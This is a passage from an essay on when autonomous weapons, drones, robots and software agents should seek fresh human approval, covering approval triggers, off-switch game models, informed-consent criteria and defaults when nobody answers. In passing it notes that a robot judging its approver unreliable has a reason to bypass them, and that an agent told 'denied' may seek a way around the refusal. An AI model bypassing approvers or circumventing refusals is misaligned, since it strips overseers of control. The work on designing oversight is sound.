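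Devitt replies that machines differ from patients because people can limit what machines do. A commander could write a directive covering only the functions that behave acceptably, and the system would not change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised.

This deals with only part of the objection. Patients do change their minds, but directives also fail when the situation differs from the one the patient imagined. A machine that never departs from its instructions makes this second problem worse, because a doctor or relative can consider what the patient would have wanted, while the machine can only compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive. That comparison may also be wrong. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck when the enemy has only put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool it.

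Devitt's own example from military history also makes the reply less convincing. In the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green. Devitt concludes that both commanders and autonomous systems need to be agile. It is hard to see how a system can be agile if it can't depart from an authorised set of actions.

The reply works best for narrow tasks where little can change. Devitt mentions robots that search collapsed tunnels for miners, a task with a clear aim and few ways to cause new harm. A weapon that patrols a town for a week would need a far longer directive, and the people writing it would be much more likely to miss something.

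### When there is no one to ask

Commanders sometimes have to rely on limits set in advance, however imperfect, because nobody could answer a request for consent in time. Missile defence is the clearest case. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected American warships since 1980, searches for threats, evaluates them and fires without operator input during the engagement, as Sari describes. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in ten seconds, so the crew could lose the ship if the gun had to wait for someone to check the screen and approve.

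The crew's main decision is when to switch the gun on. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used such systems mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. A simple rule about what to shoot at can work there, but it would be much more dangerous near an airport, however well the gun performed.

Jamming creates a similar problem for small attack drones, which both sides have used in large numbers in Ukraine. Some now have autonomous final guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, and onboard software steers the drone through the last stretch even if jamming cuts the link. At 90 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds. The pilot's decision is therefore recent, but with the link cut, nobody can cancel the attack if a child walks up to the vehicle.

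Suppose a pilot chooses a vehicle for a drone to attack, but the vehicle drives behind a building and the drone loses sight of it. If the drone's instructions let it look for another vehicle, it could attack something the pilot never saw, which would make the pilot's decision much less useful. A commander can instead require the drone to crash in open ground or disarm itself, which it can do without a communications link.

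Undersea missions have the opposite problem, because they are slow. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for weeks. Devitt mentions that it could damage a protected reef or stray into another country's waters. Even with a perfect link, watching it constantly would do little good, because people lose concentration when almost nothing happens.

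But a slow mission often leaves time to ask. The vehicle could stop short of the reef, surface and wait for instructions, if surfacing didn't give away its position. Devitt describes a surface vessel, the Ocius Bluebottle, that sails autonomously during surveillance and switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision. A lost link therefore rules out asking only if waiting to reconnect would have unacceptable consequences.

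### An authorisation for a survey drone

Limits set in advance needn't be long or complicated. Suppose a river authority wants to inspect a flood embankment after a storm. The survey manager has read the drone's test results, watched the flight in simulation and signed this authorisation:

- Area: the river between the road bridge and the weir, up to 100 metres from either bank.
- Time: 12 March, from 9 a.m. to 11 a.m.
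- Permitted acts: fly between 40 and 80 metres above the ground, photograph the embankment and measure its height. Descend to 20 metres to photograph a crack.
- Forbidden acts: follow people, film them more than the survey requires, or land anywhere except the launch site.
- Conditions for stopping: return to the launch site if the battery falls below 30%, the wind exceeds 10 metres a second, another aircraft comes within 500 metres or the link fails for more than a minute.

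At 10.15 the drone's camera picks up a man on the roof of a car surrounded by floodwater, 200 metres from the river. The drone could hover above the car to guide a rescue boat, but it would have to leave its area, film the man and abandon the survey. If it keeps to the authorisation, it carries on photographing the embankment.

The manager set the limit on the area and the rule against filming people to protect the neighbours' privacy, but the man on the car would presumably be glad to be filmed. The drone is following the manager's rules in a case where the manager would want them broken.

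The manager could add a rule that the drone must stay with anyone in danger. The drone would then have to distinguish the man from someone calmly watching the flood from a balcony. The rule also wouldn't cover a breach in the embankment just beyond the weir, where a photograph might save a village. The manager can keep adding rules, but they will always leave some situations out.

A re-consent request is useful here. The drone requests permission to leave its area and hover over the car, and the manager decides based on the actual situation. The original limits still cover the rest of the flight, so the manager doesn't have to approve every photograph.

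The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, calls for a way for humans to retake control even of weapons that reliably comply with the law. Jensen and Sharp recall a Soviet officer who declined to report an incoming missile attack, although the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. No missiles were coming, and they credit the officer with averting a nuclear war. He was on duty in front of the warning system, whereas the survey manager may be in a meeting and won't intervene unless the drone sends a request.

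The drone can make that request only if its software detects something the authorisation doesn't cover. If the software detects only cracks, the drone will photograph the man on the car and continue the survey without making the request.

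## Deciding which actions need fresh approval

The survey drone needs a trigger that makes it ask about the man on the car but not about every photograph. Designers can base the trigger on category, so that certain kinds of action always need approval; on change, so that the system asks when the facts behind its permission no longer hold; or on expected loss, so that it asks when asking should do more good than harm.

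### Sorting actions into categories

The simplest approach is to list the actions that always need approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers of software agents to require explicit human confirmation before irreversible actions, such as sending an email, deleting a file or buying something.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a more detailed scheme for weapons. They reject any single rule for all of them. The Dutch government's view, that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack, is too loose for a weapon that circles for hours looking for targets. But a rule that allowed no autonomy at all would forbid defences against incoming rockets, which few people object to. They therefore match the control to the weapon and its use, with five levels that they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

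| Level | What the person does | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
| L3 | Approves a target that software has selected | For targets that people already chose during planning, or for attacks on people or occupied objects where there are no civilians, such as the high seas |
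| L4 | Supervises, and can override the software or abort the attack | For purely defensive systems that fire only at objects |
| L5 | Nothing after activation | Never, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target is still reliably traceable to a person |

If-then rules assign each weapon to a level based on its mission, where the mission takes place and how the weapon works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, then a person must supervise it and be able to override its choices. An ability to loiter, learn or fly in a swarm counts in favour of L1 or L2, because it makes a weapon harder to predict. Every weapon would stay at L1 or L2 unless states agreed on an exception.

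A re-consent request is L3 on this scale, so Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it too weak for most attacks. One example is the drone swarm whose target tanks have scattered, because it is on the offensive, it flies as a swarm, and the tanks are no longer where the brigade expected them. Under the default, the swarm would have to show the brigade several tanks and let someone choose, rather than propose one for approval. Choosing at least requires a comparison, although a person who always picks the first suggestion has no more control than one who always presses "yes".

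The categories can be hard to apply. In an earlier version of the scheme, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted L4 for any weapon with only defensive functions. But a robotic sentry guarding a border against people is also defensive, and another of their rules required at least L3 for it. The later version removes the conflict by limiting L4 to defence against objects.

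The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one of its modes, the operator marks out a "kill box" and the missile searches it for a target. The missile can't loiter, so the operator needs to be convinced that there are valid targets in the box. Amoroso and Tamburrini nevertheless think the missile, not the operator, chooses the target, and they would not make an exception for it. They do accept a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank twice. An early version of the Brimstone had only the autonomous mode, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

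A category trigger works however confident the software is. If deleting a file always needs approval, an agent that is wrongly confident still has to ask. The disadvantage is that the trigger treats every action in the category the same way. The agent must ask about a temporary file as well as the only copy of a contract, and the user may stop reading the requests before the contract comes up.

### Asking when something has changed

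Permission usually depends on facts that can change. Kadaboina's Anumati protocol, in which one software agent consents to the terms of another's service, lists three changes that require consent again. They also make sense for robots and weapons:

| What has changed | In Anumati | For a patrol robot | For a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The service publishes new terms | A tenant forbids the robot to enter its offices | The commander receives stricter rules of engagement |
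| Capability | The agent that consented gets a new model, tools or settings | An update changes how the robot tells voices from televisions | A drone gets new target-recognition software |
| Principal | The agent now acts for someone else | Another firm takes over security in the building | Another officer takes command |

The capability trigger, perhaps the least obvious, requires fresh consent when the agent itself changes. Kadaboina's reason is that the software that interpreted the terms may no longer be the software that acts on them. Anumati therefore stores a fingerprint with each consent, a short code computed from the agent's model, tools and settings. If any of these changes, the fingerprint changes too, and the agent may not use the service until it has consented again. A commander has a similar reason to withdraw permission after an update, because the tests and rehearsals that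 justified the permission were done with the old software.

Kadaboina acknowledges three problems with this:

- Any change to the fingerprint counts, so a small edit to the agent's instructions triggers re-consent just as a new model does. It isn't clear how to define a "material" change.
- The agent reports its own fingerprint, and the service can't check it. An army that relied on this trigger would want to compute the fingerprint itself instead of trusting the supplier.
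- Stopping at once can disrupt a long task. Kadaboina suggests a grace period, in which the agent finishes what it has started but begins nothing new. That would suit a patrol robot halfway down a corridor. A drone whose target has just gone onto a no-strike list should finish its flight but not its attack.

Anumati's triggers also miss changes in the outside world. None of them would make the survey drone ask about the man on the car, because its rules, software and manager have not changed. To cover such cases, whoever gives permission has to write down the facts the permission depends on, such as "the compound is unoccupied", and the system has to check them. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for planned targets works similarly, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing has happened that affects the attack's lawfulness.

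Some systems can't check the relevant facts. Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital during that time, and that the Harpy has limited ability to tell things apart. If a weapon can't recognise a school, it can't request fresh approval when a target is next to one. Its commander could instead let the permission expire after half an hour. The weapon would need only a clock to apply this limit, and someone would have to look at the area again before any later attack.

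### Comparing the expected losses

A trigger based on expected loss takes into account how likely a mistake is and whether the approver would catch it. The calculation uses six quantities:

- *p*: the chance that the action is wrong;
- *d*: the chance that the approver catches a wrong action;
- *L*: the loss avoided when the approver catches one;
- *f*: the chance that the approver refuses a right action;
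- *G*: the cost of refusing a right action;
- *c*: the cost of asking, including the approver's time and any delay.

If the system acts without asking, the expected loss is *p*·*L*. If it asks, some wrong actions still get through, the approver refuses some right ones, and the request itself has a cost. The expected loss is then *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*G* + *c*. Asking is better when this is less than *p*·*L*, which simplifies to:

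*p*·*d*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*f*·*G* + *c*

The left side is the loss that the approver prevents, and the right side is the loss that asking causes. With the invented values *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.7, *L* = 1,000, *f* = 0.05, *G* = 50 and *c* = 2, the left side is 14 and the right side is 4.45, so the system should ask. If *d* falls to 0.1, the left side falls to 2, and asking does more harm than good. With the other values unchanged, asking is worthwhile only if the approver catches at least about 22% of wrong actions.

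This doesn't mean that the system should act alone whenever the approver is careless, because it can also do nothing. Doing nothing costs (1 − *p*)·*G*, the value of the right actions that the system gives up. With the same invented numbers, the best choice depends on *p* as follows:

| Approver | Act without asking | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of wrong actions | *p* below 0.6% | *p* from 0.6% to 13% | *p* above 13% |
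| Catches 10% of wrong actions | *p* below 4.4% | *p* from 4.4% to 4.8% | *p* above 4.8% |

An approval step makes a wide range of risky actions worth attempting if the approver reviews them carefully. If the approver rarely catches mistakes, the step makes almost no difference, so the designer should let the system act alone when the action is safe enough to automate and forbid the action otherwise.

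Researchers have published simpler versions of this rule. In one, from *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a language model acts alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*/*L*, in the notation used here. The formula gives this threshold if the approver never makes a mistake (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0). With *c* = 2 and *L* = 1,000, the model would have to be 99.8% sure before acting alone, so it would make a great many requests.

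*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can pass a task to a senior agent, which gets it right with probability *q*. After finishing the task, the junior agent should pass it on if its confidence in its own answer is below *q* − *c*/*L*. If the senior agent is right 90% of the time, a junior agent with well-calibrated confidence of 95% should keep the task. This rule suits a senior agent that redoes the task. An approver who only reviews a proposal may do much worse than their general competence suggests, so *d* is the better measure for a re-consent request.

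### Why fewer requests can catch more

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but approvers may pay less attention the more often the system asks. In the example, asking about any action with a 2% chance of being wrong is worthwhile if *d* is 0.7. If asking about all of them wears the approver down until *d* is 0.1, none of the requests is worthwhile. A designer therefore has to choose the whole set of requests together.

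Suppose a system takes 200 actions, of which 4 are wrong. These numbers are also invented.

| | Ask about all 200 | Ask about the 20 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions among those the approver sees | 4 | 3.6 |
| Chance of catching each one | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Wrong actions caught, on average | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Right actions refused, on average (*f* = 0.05) | 9.8 | 0.8 |

The approver sees a tenth as many requests and catches about six times as many mistakes. The example assumes that the system is very good at picking out risky actions, but it doesn't need to be. If it picked 20 actions at random, they would contain 0.4 mistakes on average and the approver would catch 0.28, which is worse than asking about everything. To do better than asking about everything, the 20 have to contain more than about 0.57 of the 4 mistakes, or 14%, compared with 10% for a random choice. So even poor sorting is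 enough if attention improves as much as the example assumes, which would have to be tested in studies of real approvers.

Requests for approval also compete for a person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several software agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent can ask, search for the missing information itself or work on other parts of its task. The right moment to ask is not just a matter of how unsure the agent is. If other parts of the task are still open, asking early may be better, because the agent can keep working while it waits. The best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so no ranking that scores each task separately is always optimal.

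Wang and colleagues' solution estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it lost 18% to 31% less time on average than three standard rules for when to ask. Agents can also withdraw a question if they find the answer first, which spares the person some work. But Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct. A real approver who hurries through the queue could make mistakes that cancel out the time saved.

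### The off-switch game

In the approaches described so far, the designer decides when the system asks for approval. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a machine would have any reason of its own to let a person stop it. Their robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide. The person knows how good the action would be and allows it only if it would do more good than harm.

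Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot gains 4 by waiting rather than acting at once, which is the expected loss the person prevents.

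Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In the formula, their result is the case where *d* is 1 and both *f* and *c* are 0, so nothing counts against asking.

The gain from waiting disappears if the person's answers don't depend on whether the action is good. If the person in the example says yes to everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Letting the child stop the car would be reckless, because a toddler could hardly judge whether anything was wrong with the driving.

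They also work out the gain when the person is only partly reliable and the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how much the chance of a yes rises as the action gets better, E[π′] is its average, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the person's answer. The second is the loss if the person overruled the robot at random. If the person's answers don't depend on how good the action is, the first term is zero and the robot can't gain by waiting.

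Their model of human error probably underestimates how often approvers make serious mistakes. It assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, but someone who has already answered 200 requests may approve a disastrous action as readily as a trivial one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for more kinds of human error, and notes that people may be unable to process the data in time, as when stocks are traded in milliseconds.

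The game also implies that a robot that rightly judges its approver to be unreliable has a reason to bypass them. If designers don't want to leave that judgement to the robot, they have to make the request for renewed consent compulsory.

### When the system and the approver know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that always asking can be a mistake, even if the person is perfectly rational and asking takes no time or effort.

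In their example, a software assistant is about to run code that deletes some files. The user knows whether the computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
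| Computer has 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "May I run it?", the user's best policy is to say no for version 1.0 and yes for version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by running code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst result is a harmless failure, and asking only about code for version 2.0.

But if the assistant could tell the user which version the code is for, the user could make the right choice every time, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. Whether the system should ask therefore depends partly on how much it can put into the request. However, they also find cases where a little more communication makes it best for the system to ask less often.

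*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds costs for both sides and has them interact repeatedly. At each step the system either acts or asks, and the person either trusts it or checks. The person can correct an action only if the system asks and the person checks in the same step. If the system asks and the person trusts it, the action goes ahead, much as it does when an approver says yes without looking.

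In one experiment, a simulated robot had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The robot and its overseer both learned from a large penalty for entering lava and small ones for asking and checking. Unsafe steps fell from about 15% to none, while the rate of asking and checking fell from about 50% to 28%, mostly near the lava. The overseer didn't know the way to the goal and only picked a random safe move, so an approver can be useful without being better at the task than the system.

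A second experiment used 144 tasks for software agents, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user hasn't made clear who the guests are. The researchers set the rewards so that asking at the risky steps was better than always asking or never asking, and the agent and a language model playing the human learned to coordinate at those steps. The model was trained for its role alongside the agent and didn't get tired or bored, so the result is weak evidence of how well real people would learn to check at the right moments.

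### Noticing that it is time to ask

Every trigger depends on the system detecting that its condition has been met. A system can easily detect that a set time has passed, that it has crossed a boundary on a map or that its software has changed. It is harder for it to detect a civilian, and harder still to detect that it is probably wrong.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight language models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since overtaken. The models made predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then chose whether to act on each prediction or refer it to a person. They overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. They also differed greatly in how readily they referred predictions. When the researchers told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini referred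 half of its predictions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano still referred half at 91%.

Training fixed the easy part of the problem, which is the arithmetic of deciding when to ask. The researchers taught one model to work out the expected cost of acting, and it then made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of task it hadn't trained on. But this worked because the prompt gave the model *p*, how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Knowing *p* is the difficult part, and without it the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%.

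Errors in *p* matter most when the system is overconfident. In the invented example with a careful approver, the system should ask whenever *p* is above 0.6%. If the true value is 2% but the system estimates 0.5%, it acts without asking, and the approver never learns there was anything to check.

A designer can reduce this risk by combining triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule under which an agent asks if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. An overconfident agent would not set off the first trigger but would still have to ask before deleting a file. The designer could add a fourth trigger for changes in policy, software or command. Each trigger adds requests, though, so it has to catch enough mistakes to justify the attention it takes.

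### Reasons to ask that have nothing to do with errors

The formula counts only errors and how bad they are. As *p* approaches zero, it always favors acting without asking. But people may also want approval to keep someone responsible, to respect the person affected, or to leave room for mercy, and these reasons still apply when the system is accurate. The formula would even count a soldier who spares a lawful target as an approver who refuses a right action.

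Overman and Bayati openly make a similar assumption in their model. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the system benefits from acting instead of asking, the person can't be worse off for it. One condition is that being asked has no separate value for the person. Anyone who thinks a human decision to kill matters in itself would reject that condition.

Making *L* large wouldn't solve this, because the left side of the formula would still be zero for an action that is certainly right. A category trigger is a better choice when the approval itself matters. If the security firm has promised its tenants that a person will consider every forced entry, the patrol robot has to ask before forcing any door, even if it has never been wrong.

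## Making a request that a person can answer

The patrol robot may ask before forcing every door, but the guard must also be able to give a real answer. That depends on what the request shows, who receives it and how long it stays open. Medical ethics has the most developed account of what makes consent valid, and much of it applies to requests from machines.

### What makes a yes valid

Writers on informed consent usually name five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, the philosophers Faden and Beauchamp (1986) think this list describes hospital rules better than it defines consent. A doctor who needs an operation may already understand it without any disclosure. On their definition, patients give informed consent when they intentionally authorise a professional to do something, with substantial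 understanding and without substantial control by others.

People who authorise an act do more than go along with it. They take responsibility for it and lend someone else their authority to carry it out. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal does neither. An approver is in much the same position if they read the request as a notice of what the machine is about to do.

Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with consent that only satisfies an institution's rules. Under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not. A log of who pressed "yes" and when proves consent only in this weaker sense. Faden and Beauchamp think one set of rules is better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more real authorisations, rejects fewer real ones and accepts fewer that aren't real.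 A designer could compare two approval screens in the same way, but would have to test what approvers understood instead of counting how often they clicked "yes".

Singh applies consent to software agents, with nine criteria in three groups:

- Objective: the consent is visible to others, and nobody coerces it.
- Subjective: the person is mentally fit, means to consent, pays attention, and has true and complete beliefs about the matter.
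- Practical: the rules allow this person to consent, and whoever asks neither dominates nor misleads them.

Attention is a useful addition, because a competent and well-informed officer can still press "yes" by reflex. Singh also criticises "notice and choice", a doctrine from the 1960s under which a company respects people's privacy if it tells them what it will do with their data and asks them to agree. The doctrine spread because it is easy to implement, but people can't negotiate the terms or work out how companies will combine their data. Singh wants requests for consent to be "explicit yet not tedious", but sets out a research programme rather than a tested design.

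For a machine's request, the five elements come to roughly this:

| Condition | What it requires of the request |
|---|---|
| Competence | It goes to someone who can judge this kind of action at this moment |
| Disclosure | It shows the act, its likely effects, what has changed, how unsure the system is and what else it could do |
| Understanding | The approver can take this in before time runs out |
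| Voluntariness | The approver can refuse as easily as agree, and without penalty |
| Authorisation | The system acts only on a deliberate yes to this particular act |

### Why an officer is not a patient

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient who consents agrees to something another person does to them, under a certain description. Consent can make surgery permissible when it would otherwise be an assault, because the patient waives their own right. An officer who approves a strike cannot waive the rights of the people under the drone, so the strike must already be lawful on other grounds.

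The standards for an approver should therefore be stricter in some ways than those for a patient. Patients can often ask a doctor to spare them the details, but an officer shouldn't be able to, since knowing the details protects other people. Hospitals have a reason not to set the threshold for competence too high, because anyone who falls below it loses a say over their own body. Nobody has a comparable right to approve strikes, so an army can demand much more competence.

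In medicine, a patient's refusal often stands even when the patient knows too little to give valid consent. A machine should likewise accept a hasty or ill-informed refusal, at least where doing nothing is safe.

### Who may answer

Competence depends on the task and the moment. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a patient may be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one, or may be competent this week but not next. So an approver's rank or job title is weak evidence that they can judge a particular request at four in the morning.

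Software agents raise the more basic problem of whether a person is answering at all. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes rules for harnesses, the programs that carry out a language model's actions. An agent that starts work on a schedule, with nobody there, should immediately refuse anything that needs approval. Messages from other agents should never count as the user's consent. These rules come mostly from building one desktop program and testing ten others. They are hard to comply with, and Joshi's own program failed 14 of the 30 items on the resulting checklist.

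Requiring two approvers helps only if they are independent. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, treat components under common control as a single source of authority. For example, an administrator who can reset both approvers' passwords can produce both approvals. Wu, Wang and Zhang would also check who can update the software or switch off the approval step, since that person may not need approval at all.

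### What the request shows

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems on the market, 15 of which paused for approval. Some showed little more than "Allow this action?", which left users "essentially guessing". Others showed the raw command, an explanation of the risk or a comparison of a file before and after the change. The most informative displays accompanied less common kinds of approval, such as approval of whole plans, while the typical request was a single line of code.

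The approver first needs a plain description of the action and its effects. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a coloured signal to show how easily the user could reverse an action, with red meaning that it is irreversible.

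A re-consent request should also show how the new action departs from the plan the approver already agreed to. Kadaboina makes this easier for software by giving each clause of a policy a permanent label. A clause whose meaning changes gets a new label, so an agent can find the differences without rereading the whole policy.

The system's uncertainty is harder to present fairly. Lena Trabucco observes in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that an operator may react differently to a 95% probability that a target is an enemy than to a 5% probability that it isn't. The simplest remedy is to show both figures. If the software tends to be overconfident, both figures would be wrong, so the request should also include its past error rate.

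Alternatives matter because an approver who sees only one proposal can't tell whether it is the best one. Doctors usually recommend a plan, and Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* counts a recommendation among the basic elements of informed consent. A machine's recommendation is riskier because of automation bias, so it makes sense to show the evidence before the recommendation. Joshi applies a similar rule to warnings. The language model describes its own proposed action and may attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command, so the harness should display its own warning above the model's description.

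An approver can take in only so much of this information. Medical researchers who list every serious risk can produce consent forms so long that participants understand less. A short summary with details on demand is a reasonable compromise, provided that the summary includes anything likely to change the approver's answer.

### How long the approver has

According to *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023), people need time, information and awareness of the situation, among other things, to make moral decisions. A designer can estimate the time by working backwards from the last moment at which the answer matters. If an approver needs 5 seconds to notice the request, 10 to read it, 20 to look at the video and 10 to decide, the system has to ask at least 45 seconds before that moment. These figures are invented, so a designer would need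 to time real approvers, including slow ones.

If the system can't ask that early, a faster screen may save a few seconds, but it won't give the approver time to think. The designer then has to rely on limits set in advance or forbid the action.

### How much one yes covers

Faden and Beauchamp count both broad and narrow permission as authorisation. Narrow permission is easier to understand but leads to more requests. Joshi describes three widths for a saved permission: one exact command, every command that begins the same way, or everything a tool can do. An agent may reuse a permission to act outside its protected environment only if the new command matches the old one character for character. On a phone, "always allow" should apply only once, because the screen is too small for the user to read what it would cover.

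Even approval of a narrow request can go wrong if the action changes while the request is waiting. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) deals with this by saving a snapshot of the proposed action with all its details. When approval arrives, the system carries out exactly what is in the snapshot. This keeps the action the same, but the circumstances may still change. A weapon that fires at the approved coordinates ten minutes later may hit someone who has just arrived.

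Both the request and the approval therefore need an expiry. In Kadaboina's protocol, a record of consent can carry an end date. The calling agent can also accept some clauses and dispute others, and the service then blocks only the functions covered by the disputed clauses. Similarly, an approver could let a drone leave its area but not film anyone.

Withdrawing consent may not undo its effects. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that gives a restaurant the user's address, fails to get a table and tries another restaurant. The first restaurant still has the address. If several agents share a task, some may also keep working because they haven't received the withdrawal. A request for consent should therefore point out anything the user couldn't take back after agreeing.

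### Making refusal as easy as agreement

A smaller button or an extra menu can make refusal harder, and so can an organisation's rule that people must explain refusals in writing but not approvals. Wang, Li and Tian found that the most common set of choices included a way to remember the answer, such as "always allow". One click on such an option spares the user many future requests and expands what the agent may do.

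For risky actions, refusing should arguably be easier than agreeing. Joshi would let people refuse, but not approve, from a notification on a locked phone. The refusal also has to last. A language model that is told only "denied" may try again or look for a way around the refusal, so the reply should name who or what refused and state that the action did not take place. Joshi suggests stopping the agent's work after several refusals, but leaves the number open. Without a limit, an agent could keep asking until the user gives in.

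### When nobody answers

Trabucco imagines an MQ-9 Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. The drone predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operators to authorise a strike before then. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone has received no answer. It fires, and six noncombatants die.

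The drone strikes whether the operator says yes or doesn't respond, so the operator can affect the outcome only by saying no in time. This is a veto, even though the on-screen request is for authorisation.

Silence can sometimes count as consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient who doesn't protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe has agreed by convention. A user sets up a similar convention by telling an assistant to send a letter unless the user objects by noon. But the Reaper's operator was still using the fifteen seconds allowed for a response, so the operator's silence didn't signal consent.

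Trabucco raises the possibility that a campaign planner had already authorised strikes in remote areas. If so, the drone didn't need an answer, and the request misled the operator about who was deciding. If no earlier authorisation covered the strike, the operator's silence couldn't authorise it.

Proceeding on silence is also worse than the earlier example suggests, because people probably take longest over doubtful cases. In that example, 2 of the 40 unanswered proposals were mistakes, so not acting was better if a mistake did more than 19 times as much harm as a missed good action. If doubtful cases are more likely to go unanswered, and 4 of the 40 are mistakes, only 36 are good actions and the threshold falls to 9 times.

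The alternatives are to abort, hold or retreat:

| Default on silence | What the system does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Drops the action and closes the request, so a late yes has no effect | It may leave a task half done, such as a half-sewn intestine |
| Hold | Waits, with the request still open | The system may be in the way, or the approver's information may go out of date |
| Retreat | Moves to a position or state that should be safer | The retreat may itself cause harm |
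| Proceed | Carries out the action | It acts without permission, and often in the most doubtful cases |

For the Reaper, aborting would have been best, since the only loss would have been a missed strike on one vehicle. For office software, holding the action is usually enough. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposal for controlling business agents, allows a request that runs out of time to end in termination or a hold, but never in execution. Four of the five harnesses whose waiting behaviour Joshi tested wait without limit. Joshi dislikes even an automatic refusal, because it answers for the person. A request that lapses should be recorded as expired, not refused. In *Agent-First Tool API*, only the proposed action waits, and the agent can continue with other work.

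#### When stopping is dangerous

A power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing others to swerve. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that hundreds of stopped taxis could block emergency services in an earthquake or a fire.

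A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a blackout produces 50 a minute. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits a quarter of an hour. A single event can easily set off every car's trigger, so a system that holds safely when one car sends a request may fail when a whole fleet sends them at once.

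Waymo first had its cars retreat by pulling over and parking. It then announced an update that would let them cross dark intersections "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). The company thus chose to rely more on prior authorisation.

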